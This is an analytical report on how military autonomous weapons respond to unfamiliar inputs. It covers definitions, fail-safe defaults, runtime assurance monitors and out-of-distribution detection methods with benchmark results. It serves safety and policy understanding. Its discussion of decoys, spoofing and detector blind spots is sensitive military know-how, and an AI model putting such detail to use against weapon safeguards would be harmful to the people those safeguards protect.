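# How military autonomous systems should respond to inputs they do not recognize

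## Autonomous weapons and the inputs they may not recognize

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Every such weapon relies on a description of its targets, which engineers wrote in advance or software learned from examples. Battlefields contain many things that these descriptions do not cover, such as a drone model that first flew last month or a soldier who has just thrown away a rifle. These are unrecognized inputs, meaning any object, sensor reading or situation outside what the designers built or trained the system to classify, whether or not the system detects the mismatch.

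When an autonomous weapon receives an input it does not recognize, its behaviour depends partly on its default response, which designers chose for cases where the normal decision rule gives no valid answer. The weapon can hold fire, break off the attack, ask an operator, carry on, or shoot in defence of whatever it guards. People can die after any of these responses. The default applies only if the system detects that something is wrong, and it may often fail to do so.

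### Who selects the target

This report uses the definition of an autonomous weapon in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. The definition depends on whether an operator or software selects the target, meaning identifies a particular target or group of targets to engage. A semi-autonomous weapon may do nearly everything except select the target, which an operator does, while an autonomous weapon's software makes that selection itself. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that selects and fires without waiting for anyone, but lets an operator step in and end the engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

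The Israeli Harpy drone, in service since the early 1990s, finds and destroys radar emitters. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), it arguably meets the American definition of an autonomous weapon. The Switchblade 600, a loitering munition (a small flying bomb that can wait over an area before it strikes), is an example of a semi-autonomous weapon. Its earlier versions could chase a target after losing the data link, but only if a person had already selected that target. An example of an operator-supervised weapon would be a ship's gun that fires by itself at incoming missiles while a sailor watches the display, ready to stop it.

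The same hardware can fall into different classes depending on how it is operated. Anduril, an American defence company, markets its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", which would make them operator-supervised. But Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive described an operator making the final call to engage or abort. Under that procedure, the Altius is a semi-autonomous weapon, but its class could change if its owners changed the procedure.

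Analysts also disagree about how much autonomy has been fielded. Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, a Russian loitering munition that appeared in February 2025, as autonomous, and it can reportedly perceive, select and engage targets with no operator involved. *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, holds that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end" autonomy on a single platform and that the V2U comes closest, though it later refers to Russia fielding fully autonomous systems. Part of the disagreement is probably about definitions. Bondar and Mande's standard requires a machine that takes a goal, plans its own route, navigates without GPS, finds the target and chooses how to strike it. The American definition requires much less, and a 1990s drone that homes on radar signals arguably meets it.

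Governments have been slow to agree on a definition of autonomous weapons. In March, the US Congressional Research Service (2026) found no agreed definition in international use. The Italian Foreign Ministry (2026) reported that by September the 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had agreed on the basic elements of one. An earlier draft from their expert group, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a weapon that can "identify, select, and engage" a target without intervention. Including "identify" is useful because unfamiliar inputs disturb identification more than the other steps.

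Semi-autonomous weapons can also encounter inputs they do not recognize. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, but the drones could continue identifying and prioritizing targets by onboard computer vision after losing the pilot's signal. If that happened, software had to handle any unfamiliar object on the tarmac. The problem can arise without artificial intelligence too. *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn, Assaad and Tessier, 2025) points out that designers can automate a function without any AI technique. A system that relies on a fixed list of radar signatures can encounter one that is not on the list, just as a trained neural network can encounter an input outside what it learned to recognize.

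### The steps of an engagement

An engagement is the sequence from detecting an object to using force against it. The Department of Defense lists the functions that a weapon may automate in this sequence, which are acquiring, tracking and identifying potential targets, alerting operators to them, prioritizing them, timing the shot, and guiding the munition at the end of its flight. For most purposes, five steps are enough: detect, track, classify, select, and engage. Suppose a gun with a radar and a camera guards a base against attack drones, and a lost pilot in an ultralight aircraft flies low towards the fence.

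*Detect.* The radar receives an echo, and software filters out clutter such as birds and rain. The filter can also remove unfamiliar objects. If it discards anything slow and faint, a slow drone made of foam never reaches the later steps, so no default response is triggered.

The tracking software links successive echoes into a path with a speed and a heading. It assumes limits on how objects move, so one that hovers, drops and turns sharply can break the track in two. Two objects flying close together can merge into one track. The ultralight gives a clean track at about the speed of a drone.

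In the classification step, the software uses speed, shape, heat or radio signals to assign the track to a class. Most problems with unfamiliar inputs start here, because the list of classes was written in advance and may not include "ultralight".

In the selection step, rules use an object's label to decide whether it is a target. For example, they select an object labelled "attack drone" if it is inside the defended zone and approaching. The rules do not check the label, so they will also select any object wrongly labelled "attack drone" that meets the same conditions.

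In the *engage* step, the gun times its shots and fires, which takes seconds. A loitering munition may fly for many minutes between target selection and impact, and the scene can change in that time. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, 2016) lists a changed environment and a changed context for lethal force after launch among the possible causes of failure.

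Conn and colleagues warn that an early mistake can spread from one linked component to the next. These components may also be spread across several machines. Delta, the Ukrainian battlefield management software that CSIS describes, takes in data from drones, commercial satellites, acoustic sensors and reports that civilians send through chatbots. When a system of this kind assigns a target to a munition, the target may have been identified far away and some time earlier. A munition that receives only coordinates cannot detect that the object there looks odd unless its designers gave it a sensor and programmed it to check.

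### Four kinds of unrecognized input

Everything a sensor records is new in a weak sense, since no two camera frames are the same. Engineers train machine-learning models to give useful output on data the models have not processed before. Problems arise when an input differs from the training examples in a way that matters for the decision. This can happen in four ways, which call for different remedies.

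An object may not belong to any class the system has. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* counts around 400 types of drone fielded by Ukraine alone, so a library of drone types compiled for that war is likely to go out of date quickly. Civilian objects can also be unfamiliar, such as a home-built tractor or an ultralight aircraft. UNIDIR lists civilian objects that a system may falsely identify as targets among the causes of failure. A closer look does not help much here, because even a perfectly sharp picture of an ultralight will not match any class if the system has no class for ultralights.

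A system may also fail to recognize a familiar object because the view is poor or the setting is unfamiliar. A truck with a cold engine may be nearly invisible to a thermal camera when the ground around it is the same temperature. Dust hides outlines, and software trained on vehicles in open desert may do poorly with the same vehicles under snow-covered trees. If there is time, the system may well be able to identify the object by waiting, moving the sensor or using a different one.

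A familiar object can also be clearly visible but in a context that changes its status. A soldier who raises both hands to surrender still wears the uniform and may still have a weapon within reach. The label "enemy soldier" is still correct, but the surrender changes whether anyone may shoot, and a classifier that sorts people by appearance has no output for that. For weapons that would recognize people by face, posture or behaviour, Conn and colleagues pose two hard questions for testers: could the system tell that a person is out of action, wounded or surrendering, and could it assess what surrounds the person? Vehicles raise a milder version of the problem. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical drone swarm sent against a particular formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the formation has scattered. Each tank is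 still recognizable as a tank, but it is uncertain whether the swarm should now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the group its commander approved.

Finally, an enemy may have shaped the input to mislead the weapon. The Department of Defense counts jamming, spoofing (feeding a sensor false signals) and decoys among the causes of failure, alongside "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". An inflatable tank with a heater inside can draw a missile, and an attack drone that flies like a large bird may slip past the detection filter. Deception also undermines test results in a way that bad weather does not, because an enemy will look for inputs that the classifier handles badly and send more of them. If weapons recognize people, Conn and colleagues expect people to change their appearance and behaviour in response. Fighters may do this, and so may civilians who are afraid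 of the weapon.

### Noticed novelty and confident misrecognition

Suppose the software in the base's gun can label a flying object only as an attack drone, a helicopter or a bird. For each track, it gives the three classes scores that add up to 100, and the designers have set it to accept a label only if its score is at least 90. The numbers are invented, but many classifiers work roughly like this.

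The ultralight appears head-on and scores 45 for drone, 40 for helicopter and 15 for bird. In this case, called noticed novelty, no label reaches the required 90, so the program goes to its default response. A minute later the aircraft turns, bringing its engine into full view of the camera, and the scores change to 96, 3 and 1. The software labels it an attack drone and passes it on for selection. This second case is confident misrecognition, in which the system assigns an unfamiliar input to a known class with high confidence. The scores had to add up to 100 across three classes, all of them wrong, so a high score for "drone" may mean only that the object looked more like a drone than a helicopter or a bird.

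A program runs its default response only when some check fails. In the second case every check passes, and from inside the system the engagement looks the same as a correct one. This fits UNIDIR's remark that a failed system may go on working in a very altered way. Designers therefore cannot reduce confident misrecognition by choosing a more cautious default. If they replaced "fire" with "hold fire" or "ask an operator", the gun would still shoot at the ultralight, because the program never reaches the default response. A better test for unfamiliarity can help by flagging some of these cases, as can a limit that applies whatever the label, such as a boundary outside which the gun cannot fire.

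Some kinds of unfamiliar input are more likely to trigger a check than others. Poor visibility tends to spread the classifier's scores across categories, though not reliably. Jamming is usually obvious because the sensor loses its picture. A good decoy is built to earn a high score, so when it works, the classifier misidentifies it with high confidence. A surrendering soldier may be the worst case, because the classifier can be right, and justifiably confident, that he is a soldier while missing the more important fact that he is surrendering. A safe default therefore offers the least protection in some of the situations where people would most want it.

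### False engagement and missed threat

The system can make two kinds of error with the ultralight. A false engagement is the use of force against something that was not a lawful or intended target, as would happen if the gun killed a lost pilot. A missed threat occurs when the system holds fire against something that then attacks. If the same blurred track had been a drone carrying explosives, holding fire could have killed people on the base.

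For a given sensor and classifier, designers can usually reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. If they raise the required score from 90 to 99, more tracks get the default response. If that default is to hold fire, fewer pilots die and more drones get in. The Department of Defense accepts this tradeoff in its definition of failure, under which minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, not "never engaging targets".

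Institutions do not count mistaken firing and mistaken restraint in the same way. UNIDIR defines an accident as an event in which an autonomous weapon harms people whom nobody intended it to harm, or harms people at an unintended time or place. A missile that gets through because a defensive gun did not fire does not obviously qualify, since the attacker did the harm. The Pentagon has recently focused on the opposite error. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senior officials in a November 5 memo to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone capabilities as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a central task force. The memo concerns approvals by people, not software that withholds a shot, but the same counting problem applies to both. Counting delays and denials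 makes holding fire look harmful regardless of what the shots would have hit, while counting UNIDIR's accidents leaves out the harm that holding fire can allow.

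## What makes a default response fail-safe, and which responses existing systems use

Safety engineers classify designs by what happens after a failure. A design is fail-safe if a failure leads to a safe state, which is a condition the system can stay in without causing unacceptable harm. A fail-operational design keeps performing its function after a failure, because stopping would be dangerous.

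A railway signal is a simple fail-safe design. In the classic electric version, current holds the signal at green, and a weight or spring returns it to red when the current stops. A broken wire, a flat battery and a blown fuse all produce red, so the designers did not have to foresee each fault separately. That property would be very useful in a weapon that will meet situations nobody foresaw. But it works for railways because a stationary train with red signals behind it can usually wait for hours, with delay as the main consequence.

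An airliner in flight has no such option. If an engine or a flight computer fails, another has to take over at once, and the aircraft must stay fail-operational until it reaches a runway.

Autonomous weapons can resemble either the train or the airliner. A munition circling over an empty field can hold off diving, as a train can wait. A gun guarding a base is more like the airliner, because an attack drone keeps approaching while the gun does nothing. The airliner's remedy, spare parts, works poorly here because spares protect against components that break independently. Three copies of a classifier with no class for ultralight aircraft will probably all misclassify an ultralight as a drone. A different kind of sensor, such as a receiver for aircraft transponder signals, is more likely to catch the mistake, if the ultralight carries a transponder.

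### Official definitions and what they leave out

The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) defines a safe state as one in which a system poses an acceptable level of risk for its current mode and environment. For example, a system with its weapons armed is unsafe in storage or transport but counts as safe during an attack, "except to the enemy". This definition is hard to apply to unrecognized inputs, because a system that cannot identify what is in front of it may also be unable to determine which environment it is in.

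The older definitions have a different gap. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007) took its entries for "fail-safe" and "fail-operational" from a civil aviation handbook, and both describe what a system does after a malfunction. When the ultralight flies towards the base, the radar and camera are working and the software is running as written. A gun could meet the definition of fail-safe for every part that might break and still have no planned response to an unfamiliar aircraft.

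The 2021 guide addresses the problem more directly. It lists differences between training data and real mission data as a cause of undesirable behaviour. It also has a rule that the weapon should alert the operator and stop selecting or engaging targets by itself when a fault in target classification is detected. The rule does not help when the system confidently misrecognises an input, because it applies only once a fault is detected.

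The Pentagon's main safety standard gives even less guidance on this point. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, includes neither "fail-safe" nor "safe state" among its 49 mandatory definitions, although an earlier edition, *MIL-STD-882C*, defined "fail safe". The 2012 edition works with degrees of risk, defined as a mishap's severity combined with its probability. A programme reduces the risk until an official with the right authority accepts what remains. The edition now in force, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), is an amended version of 882E.

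The standard may also leave out missed threats, as UNIDIR's definition of an accident seems to. The standard defines a safety-critical function as one that directly causes a severe mishap if it operates incorrectly or fails to operate. A defensive gun that does not fire seems to fit the "fails to operate" part, but the resulting deaths may not count as a mishap. A mishap has to involve *unintentional* death, injury or damage, and the people who launched the attack drone intended to kill.

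MIL-STD-882E ranks remedies for a hazard from most to least preferred: removing it, changing the design to reduce it, adding features that interrupt a mishap in progress, adding warning devices, and using signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. A circuit that blocks the shot is therefore a stronger remedy than an alarm on the operator's screen. Where a mishap could kill, programmes should avoid relying on procedures and training alone.

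### Runtime assurance

Complex software is hard to verify, especially if it learned its behaviour from examples. Runtime assurance lets engineers use such software while limiting what it can do. They combine the complex controller with a monitor and a simple backup controller, both of which they can verify. The complex controller normally runs the system. The monitor repeatedly compares the system's condition with fixed limits and hands control to the backup if the system is about to cross one. The Department of Defense's 2021 guide cites a civil standard for unmanned aircraft, ASTM F3269-17, as a model of this arrangement.

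The monitor has to act while recovery is still possible. Suppose a drone flies at 50 metres per second straight towards the edge of its permitted area, and its backup controller can only make a level turn with the wings banked at 30 degrees. The radius of the turn is v²/(g tan φ), where v is the speed, g is gravity and φ is the bank angle. The drone will therefore travel about 440 metres farther forward before it is flying parallel to the edge. If the monitor needs one second to react, the drone travels another 50 metres, so the handover to the backup controller must begin at least 490 metres from the edge. Engineers can check this figure in flight tests without understanding how the complex controller chooses its routes.

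The example works because engineers could define the limit in terms that a sensor measures, and because turning away is a known way to stay within it. Targeting decisions often have neither a measurable limit nor a known safe action. To enforce the rule "never fire at a civilian aircraft", the monitor would have to recognize civilian aircraft, which is the task the classifier has just failed. Even if the monitor flagged the ultralight as doubtful, the backup controller would need an instruction to hold fire or shoot, and either could kill someone. Runtime assurance can reliably switch a system to a safe fallback, but only if engineers have already found one.

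A system that does not recognize an object can still enforce limits that do not depend on what the object is, such as where, when and in which direction a weapon may fire. The Department of Defense's 2007 guide describes an armed drone with a satellite-navigation lock that disables firing outside a selected area. Such a lock works regardless of how the classifier labels an object, but it does not restrict firing inside the area.

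Engineers must still examine the complex software when a monitor is in place. MIL-STD-882E places software in its highest control category if nobody and no mechanism can safely intervene before a mishap. Software that leaves time for an independent safety mechanism to intervene falls one category lower. But if the mishap could kill someone, both categories require the same full analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code.

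### Holding fire

Weapons often need no special routine to hold fire, because they attack only when something triggers an attack. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, describes this design in a history of American weapons in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). He writes that the autonomous weapons that search for targets compare what they detect with a library of approved targets and do not attack anything missing from it.

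One of Work's examples is CAPTOR, a deep-water mine that the US Navy fielded in 1979. It was anchored to the seabed, ignored surface ships, and released a torpedo if its sonar picked up a hostile submarine. Work puts the risk of an unintended attack as extremely low, partly because there were no civilian objects at that depth and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. Both reasons depend on where the mine was placed, so the same matching software would have been much more dangerous in a busy harbour.

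Engineers developed LOCAAS, a small American search missile, after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt mobile missile launchers on land. It could fly 70 miles, search a box of 62 square miles, and destroy anything that matched its target library. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders judged the risk of unintended engagements too high, especially over larger areas and longer missions. I don't read this as proof that the library failed, since Work reports no mistaken attack. It does suggest that officials thought "no match, no attack" was insufficient protection. That makes sense, because the rule doesn't protect a fuel truck that resembles a launcher, and a larger search area will usually contain more trucks.

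Holding fire is also fail-safe only if the weapon's owners can bear the consequences of waiting. A ship that fires only at known signatures may let through a new enemy missile that is not in its library.

### Aborting and self-destruction

Stopping an attack after launch requires further action, because a missile that stops guiding itself will still land somewhere. The Department of Defense's 2021 guide therefore calls for an abort function that takes the system to a safe state, for example by calling off an attack on a friendly target. An abort needs a trigger, enough time before impact, a place where the munition or its debris can fall, and protection against accidental use. The guide describes a kill switch that takes two separate actions in a fixed order, and recommends controls that let the operator complete both before a mishap. Requiring two actions helps prevent accidental aborts,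 but it also takes time, which is a problem when the munition is seconds from impact.

Self-destruction can hurt people too. A warhead that could explode safely over open desert may kill people if it explodes over a town. The guide says self-destruction should leave no unexploded ordnance and damage no other unmanned systems, and that the operator should receive a warning first.

Some of these defaults have long been public law. The 1907 Hague Convention on submarine mines requires torpedoes to become harmless after missing their target. The 1996 amended mines protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons requires at least 90 percent of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to self-destruct within 30 days. These mines must also have a backup that disables them when a component such as a battery runs down, so that no more than one in a thousand still works after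 120 days.

A self-deactivating mine is probably the weapon most like the railway signal, since losing power makes it harmless. Until its power runs out, though, it will react to a farmer stepping on it just as it would to a soldier, and up to a tenth of the mines may still be live on day 31.

### Returning, loitering and stopping

Drone designers have to plan for a lost link, when the radio connection to the operator fails. The usual options are to fly home, circle until the link returns, or land. Each needs working navigation, enough fuel, and a route that someone has checked. The Department of Defense's 2021 guide warns that a drone with no return points in its software would keep flying until it was out of range. It also describes a ground vehicle that lost its command signal and drove itself to a preset exit point at reduced speed, using sensors to avoid obstacles behind it.

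A response that is safe for one vehicle or fault can be wrong for another. Both Pentagon guides describe an unmanned boat that detected a snapped steering cable and entered its preset safe state. It then spun in circles until it ran out of fuel. Its designers had not considered how that state would affect a boat that could not steer. The guides suggest a remote shut-off switch as an alternative.

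The Department of Defense's 2007 guide required a drone to enter a "pre-determined and expected" state after losing its link. The 2021 version calls for a preconfigured *safe* state, which is harder to achieve because a predictable response can still be dangerous. A drone that flies home along a fixed route, as its operator expects, may cross the path of a helicopter. It may also arrive with a live weapon that failed to release, which moves the danger from the target area to the ground crew.

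A weapon also has to distinguish an unexpected loss of contact from a planned one. An underwater vehicle may be out of contact for most of its mission, and it would accomplish very little if it returned home every time it lost contact.

### Continuing the last authorized task

A weapon can also carry on with what its operator last approved. This needs almost no equipment beyond what the weapon already has, and guided munitions have worked this way for decades. The CBU-105, a bomb that US forces used in Iraq in 2003, releases 40 small submunitions over a group of vehicles that the operator has approved for attack. According to Work, each submunition then picks an armoured vehicle and attacks it with no further human decision.

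Approval to attack becomes less reliable with time. A radar-guided anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile, which the US Navy fielded in the early 1980s, flew to the target ship's expected position. If it found nothing there, it searched the area that the ship could have reached since launch. A ship moving at 30 knots can travel 15 nautical miles in half an hour, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 700 square nautical miles. After an hour, the circle is four times as large. Continuing the task meant searching more water with older information, and the missile might meet more ships that nobody had considered at launch. The Navy never used the missile in combat and has since retired it.

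The most worrying case is an interrupted order. The Department of Defense's 2007 guide describes a drone that has armed its weapons and received a command to fire just as the link fails. The drone turns back to base by default, but when the link returns, it might carry out the old command. Under the guide, the drone and its weapons should default to an expected state, and designers must limit how long an undelivered message remains valid. The 2021 guide extends the idea to targets. After an unexpected communications problem, a weapon should not select targets that no operator has chosen, and approval for targets an operator did choose should expire after a time that suits the mission.

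An expiry time helps with stale information but is imprecise, because a column of trucks may still be a valid target after an hour, while a soldier can surrender in a second.

### Asking an operator

The 2021 Department of Defense guide also advises programmes to have designers set confidence boundaries for a learned model. If a prediction falls outside them, the system rejects that option and refers the decision to a person. This procedure is close to what seems necessary for an unrecognized input, but the guide names no fielded weapon that follows it.

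Asking an operator what to do requires a working link, enough time, and an operator who can get information the machine lacks. The LOCAAS missile had no data link. Work notes that a link would have let people intervene, but would have added cost and given enemies something new to attack.

A design that specifies only "ask the operator" is incomplete, because the system also needs a default for the period before an answer arrives and for when nobody replies. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) writes that a weapon with a human in the loop performs a task, then stops and waits for approval, which he calls a "natural fail-safe". This is right for many weapons, but a fast missile in flight cannot stop at all. Stopping and waiting is also the same as holding fire, so it has the same weakness if the object turns out to be an attacker.

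If the weapon keeps firing while a supervisor watches, the supervisor's delay allows more damage. Scharre measures the danger by the damage a system can do between the start of a failure and its correction. If a gun engages a new object every five seconds and its supervisor needs 20 seconds to understand that something is wrong, the gun will engage about four more objects in that time. Operators have other limits, including a tendency to trust the machine's output.

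### Firing in defence

Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, found that most existing weapons able to acquire and engage targets on their own were defensive. Militaries operate these weapons under human supervision and intend them to fire by themselves only when people would have too little time to respond.

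The Department of Defense's 2007 guide describes one such setting, the AUTO-SPECIAL mode of an unnamed Navy weapon system. Once the crew switches it on, the system operates without human input. It finds objects in the air, evaluates the threat from each, and declares those that meet certain criteria to be targets. It then assigns weapons and keeps engaging the targets until they are destroyed.

AUTO-SPECIAL applies threat criteria, but the public guide does not list them, so it does not show whether the system would fire at an aircraft it does not recognize. If the criteria depend mostly on speed, height and heading, an unfamiliar aircraft could meet them without the system detecting that it was unfamiliar. If they also require an identification, the system might leave the same aircraft alone.

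This default is tolerable only if nearly everything that meets the criteria is hostile. Crews can help by keeping friendly aircraft away or by leaving the mode switched off. Work adds that Patriot, the US Army's air-defence missile system, and Aegis, its naval counterpart, can quickly return to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are in the defended airspace. In an example from the Department of Defense's 2021 guide, a self-defence weapon opened fire just after the launch of a friendly offensive weapon, and the two weapons collided. The guide's lesson is that a gun's no-fire zones have to account for moving objects and the timing of other weapons. Crews of air-defence systems have also killed friendly pilots and civilians, and have lost people by firing too late.

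### What outsiders can know about these settings

The general rules are public, in the Pentagon's safety guides, MIL-STD-882E and the treaties on mines. The settings that determine how a particular weapon treats an unfamiliar object are much harder to find. These include the contents of its target library, the confidence it requires, its threat criteria, and how long it waits after losing contact. The guides mostly describe unnamed systems, and Work's history names weapons without giving their thresholds.

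Militaries have good reason to keep these settings secret. An enemy who knew that a drone flies home after 30 seconds of jamming could turn it back with a cheap transmitter, and one who knew a ship's criteria for identifying threats could design a missile that does not meet them. Some settings are presumably classified and others only unpublished, and outsiders often cannot tell which.

Anduril's chief executive described a procedure for the Altius that assumes a working link to an operator, but his description does not cover what the drone does if the link fails first. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that people set a loitering weapon's search area, flying time and target types in advance. These settings determine when the search must end, but not whether the weapon then crashes, explodes or flies home.

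A weapon model may not have a single default response. According to the Department of Defense's 2021 guide, the preconfigured safe state can depend partly on the design and partly on what the operator enters before a mission. Two drones of the same model could therefore respond differently to losing their links under the same conditions.

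## How a system can tell that an input is unfamiliar

The gun at the base treats any object that scores below 90 as unfamiliar, but the ultralight scored 96 as an attack drone, so it passed the check. Better checks exist, but all of them miss some unfamiliar objects and flag some familiar ones.

### Why a classifier always returns a known label

A neural-network classifier usually works in two stages. It first computes a raw score, or logit, for each class on its list. The softmax formula then turns the logits into confidences that add up to 1. If zᵢ is the logit for class i and there are n classes, the confidence in class i is

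pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

The ultralight's scores of 96, 3 and 1 could have come from logits of 5.0 for "attack drone", 1.5 for "helicopter" and 0.4 for "bird". Their exponentials are 148.4, 4.5 and 1.5, which sum to 154.4. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01.

The formula has no term for "none of these", so the system had to give the ultralight one of three wrong labels. Engineers can add an "other" class, but they can fill it only with examples they have thought of, which may not include ultralights.

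Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits, which might have revealed the problem. If all three logits were lower by 4, at 1.0, −2.5 and −3.6, every exponential would shrink by the same factor. The confidences would still be 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01, even though the evidence for every class would be much weaker.

### Abstention and calibration

The gun's 90-point rule is a form of abstention, in which a classifier gives no label if its highest confidence is below a threshold. Researchers have used this as a baseline test for unfamiliar inputs since about 2017, and it takes almost no extra computation because any softmax classifier already produces the confidence score. However, the test catches a new object only when the classifier divides its confidence among several known classes.

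Better calibration gives only limited help in detecting unfamiliar inputs. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 96 percent of the labels it gives with 96 percent confidence are right. Many networks are overconfident, and a common correction, temperature scaling, divides every logit by a constant T before applying softmax. With T = 2, the ultralight's top score drops from 96 to 78 percent, which is below the gun's threshold. But the scores of real drones drop too, so the engineers must either lower the threshold or accept that the gun will abstain on many real attackers.

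Calibration also holds only for the mix of inputs on which engineers measured it. If the gun's classifier labels 100 tracks from its known classes with 96 percent confidence, it should label about 96 of them correctly. If it gives the same score to ten ultralights, which belong to none of those classes, it is correct on about 96 of 110 tracks, or 87 percent. A calibration test that used only known classes would not detect this drop.

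### Energy and distance scores

The energy score uses the overall level of the logits, which softmax throws away. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026), a study of detection methods, gives it as

E(x) = −T log (exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + … + exp(zₙ/T))

and sets T to 1. With the ultralight's original logits the energy is −log 154.4, or about −5.0. With all the logits lowered by 4, it is about −1.0. Familiar inputs tend to have lower energy, so a designer might flag everything above −3. That would catch an object with the lowered logits, even though its softmax confidence is still 96 percent.

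The ultralight at −5.0 would still get through. Ordinary training rewards a network for ranking the right class first, but does not require low logits for objects outside its list of classes. If an ultralight's engine and propeller look much like a drone's, its "drone" logit can be as high as a real drone's.

Distance scores work one step earlier in the network, on the list of numbers (features) from which it computes the logits. An engineer runs the training examples through the network, records the average features μ of each class, and estimates a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. For a new object with features h, the Mahalanobis distance to a class is

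d = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

The system flags an object if its features are too far from the average of even the nearest known class. When the features vary independently, the system calculates this distance by dividing the object's difference from the class average on each feature by that feature's standard deviation, squaring the results, adding them and taking the square root. If attack drones average 30 metres per second with a standard deviation of 5, and their wingspans average 3 metres with a standard deviation of 1, an ultralight flying at 25 metres per second with a 10-metre wingspan is one standard deviation away in speed and seven in wingspan. Its distance is √(1 + 49), or about 7.1, far outside the drone cluster.

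This example makes the method look better than it is. A network learns its own features, and one trained only to separate drones, helicopters and birds may not record wingspan if other differences were enough to tell them apart. The ultralight would then be placed among the drones. The method also assumes that each class forms a single, roughly Gaussian cloud, with the same spread for every class. A class that includes both hovering quadcopters and fixed-wing drones probably does not fit that assumption.

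### Open-set recognition

In open-set recognition, a classifier can label an input "unknown" instead of assigning it to a known class. It must still identify the known classes correctly while rejecting everything else, so designers cannot improve it simply by making it reject more inputs.

OpenMax, a method from 2016, detects unfamiliar inputs by adjusting a classifier's logits before softmax. For each of the highest-scoring classes, it measures how far the input's logits are from the class's average and compares that distance with those of the training examples farthest from the average. The more unusual the distance, the more of that class's score OpenMax moves to an extra "unknown" class. The results depend on how many of these extreme examples the engineer uses, and, like the distance score, OpenMax cannot reject a new object whose logits are close to a known class's average.

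A version for drones uses their radio signals. In *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026), a network turns each signal into features, and the software finds the nearest known drone model by Mahalanobis distance. It accepts that model's name only if the distance is below a limit:

τ = (average distance within the model) + 3 × (standard deviation of those distances)

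If signals from one drone model lie an average of 2.0 from its centre, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the limit is 3.5, three standard deviations above the average. The software labels a signal at 3.2 as that model. It marks a signal at 5.0 as unknown and adds it to a pool, where it later groups similar signals as possible new models.

The "three standard deviations" rule controls how many known drones the system rejects (about one in 740 if the distances follow a normal distribution), but not how many unknown drones it accepts as known. For example, a new model with the same commercial radio as an old one could easily fall within the limit.

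### How researchers measure detection

One of the two numbers researchers usually report is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen unfamiliar input as less familiar than a randomly chosen familiar one. Perfect ranking gives 100 percent and guessing gives 50. AUROC summarizes performance across all possible thresholds, so it does not describe how a weapon with one fixed threshold will behave.

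The other number is the false-positive rate at 95 percent detection, or FPR95. In most of this literature, "detection" means accepting a *familiar* input. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) defines FPR95 as the probability that a new input passes as familiar when the threshold accepts 95 percent of familiar ones. An FPR95 of 50 percent means that the system fails to flag half of the new objects. For someone worried about wrongful attacks, that is much worse than a false-alarm rate of 50 percent.

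*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives both numbers for established methods on five sets of photographs. These are the averages:

| Method | AUROC (%) | FPR95: new images passed as familiar (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 81.6 | 57.1 |
| Energy score | 84.0 | 50.5 |
| OpenMax | 83.5 | 48.2 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 66.7 | 71.9 |

ReAct, which limits unusually large values inside the network before computing a score, did better than all four but still accepted 42 percent of new images as familiar. These figures are averages, and results varied widely between image sets. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 89.8 percent on pictures of textures, but 48.5 percent, slightly worse than guessing, on SSB-hard, a set whose new classes closely resemble the familiar ones. A weapon is likely to face the harder problem, because an unfamiliar object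 such as an ultralight can resemble a familiar one such as a drone.

### Experiments on radar and overhead images

*Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, a July 2025 review, found that this kind of detection had received relatively little attention in remote sensing. The existing public experiments cover vehicles and scenes viewed from above, which is at least closer to a weapon's view than ordinary photographs are.

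In *OpenEarthSensing*, Xiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 157,674 overhead and aerial images in 189 classes. They trained networks on satellite images from 94 classes and held out the other 95, of which 48 differed clearly from the training classes and 47 were more similar. Plain softmax confidence beat most methods that need special training. A larger problem was that average detection performance fell by about 20 to 30 percent when images of the familiar classes came from a different angle, height, resolution or time, and by about 30 to 40 percent when they came from a different type of sensor, such as an infrared camera. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to detectors often mistaking familiar classes for new ones. Only 37 of the 189 classes are objects and the rest are scenes, so the exact figures may not apply to vehicles.

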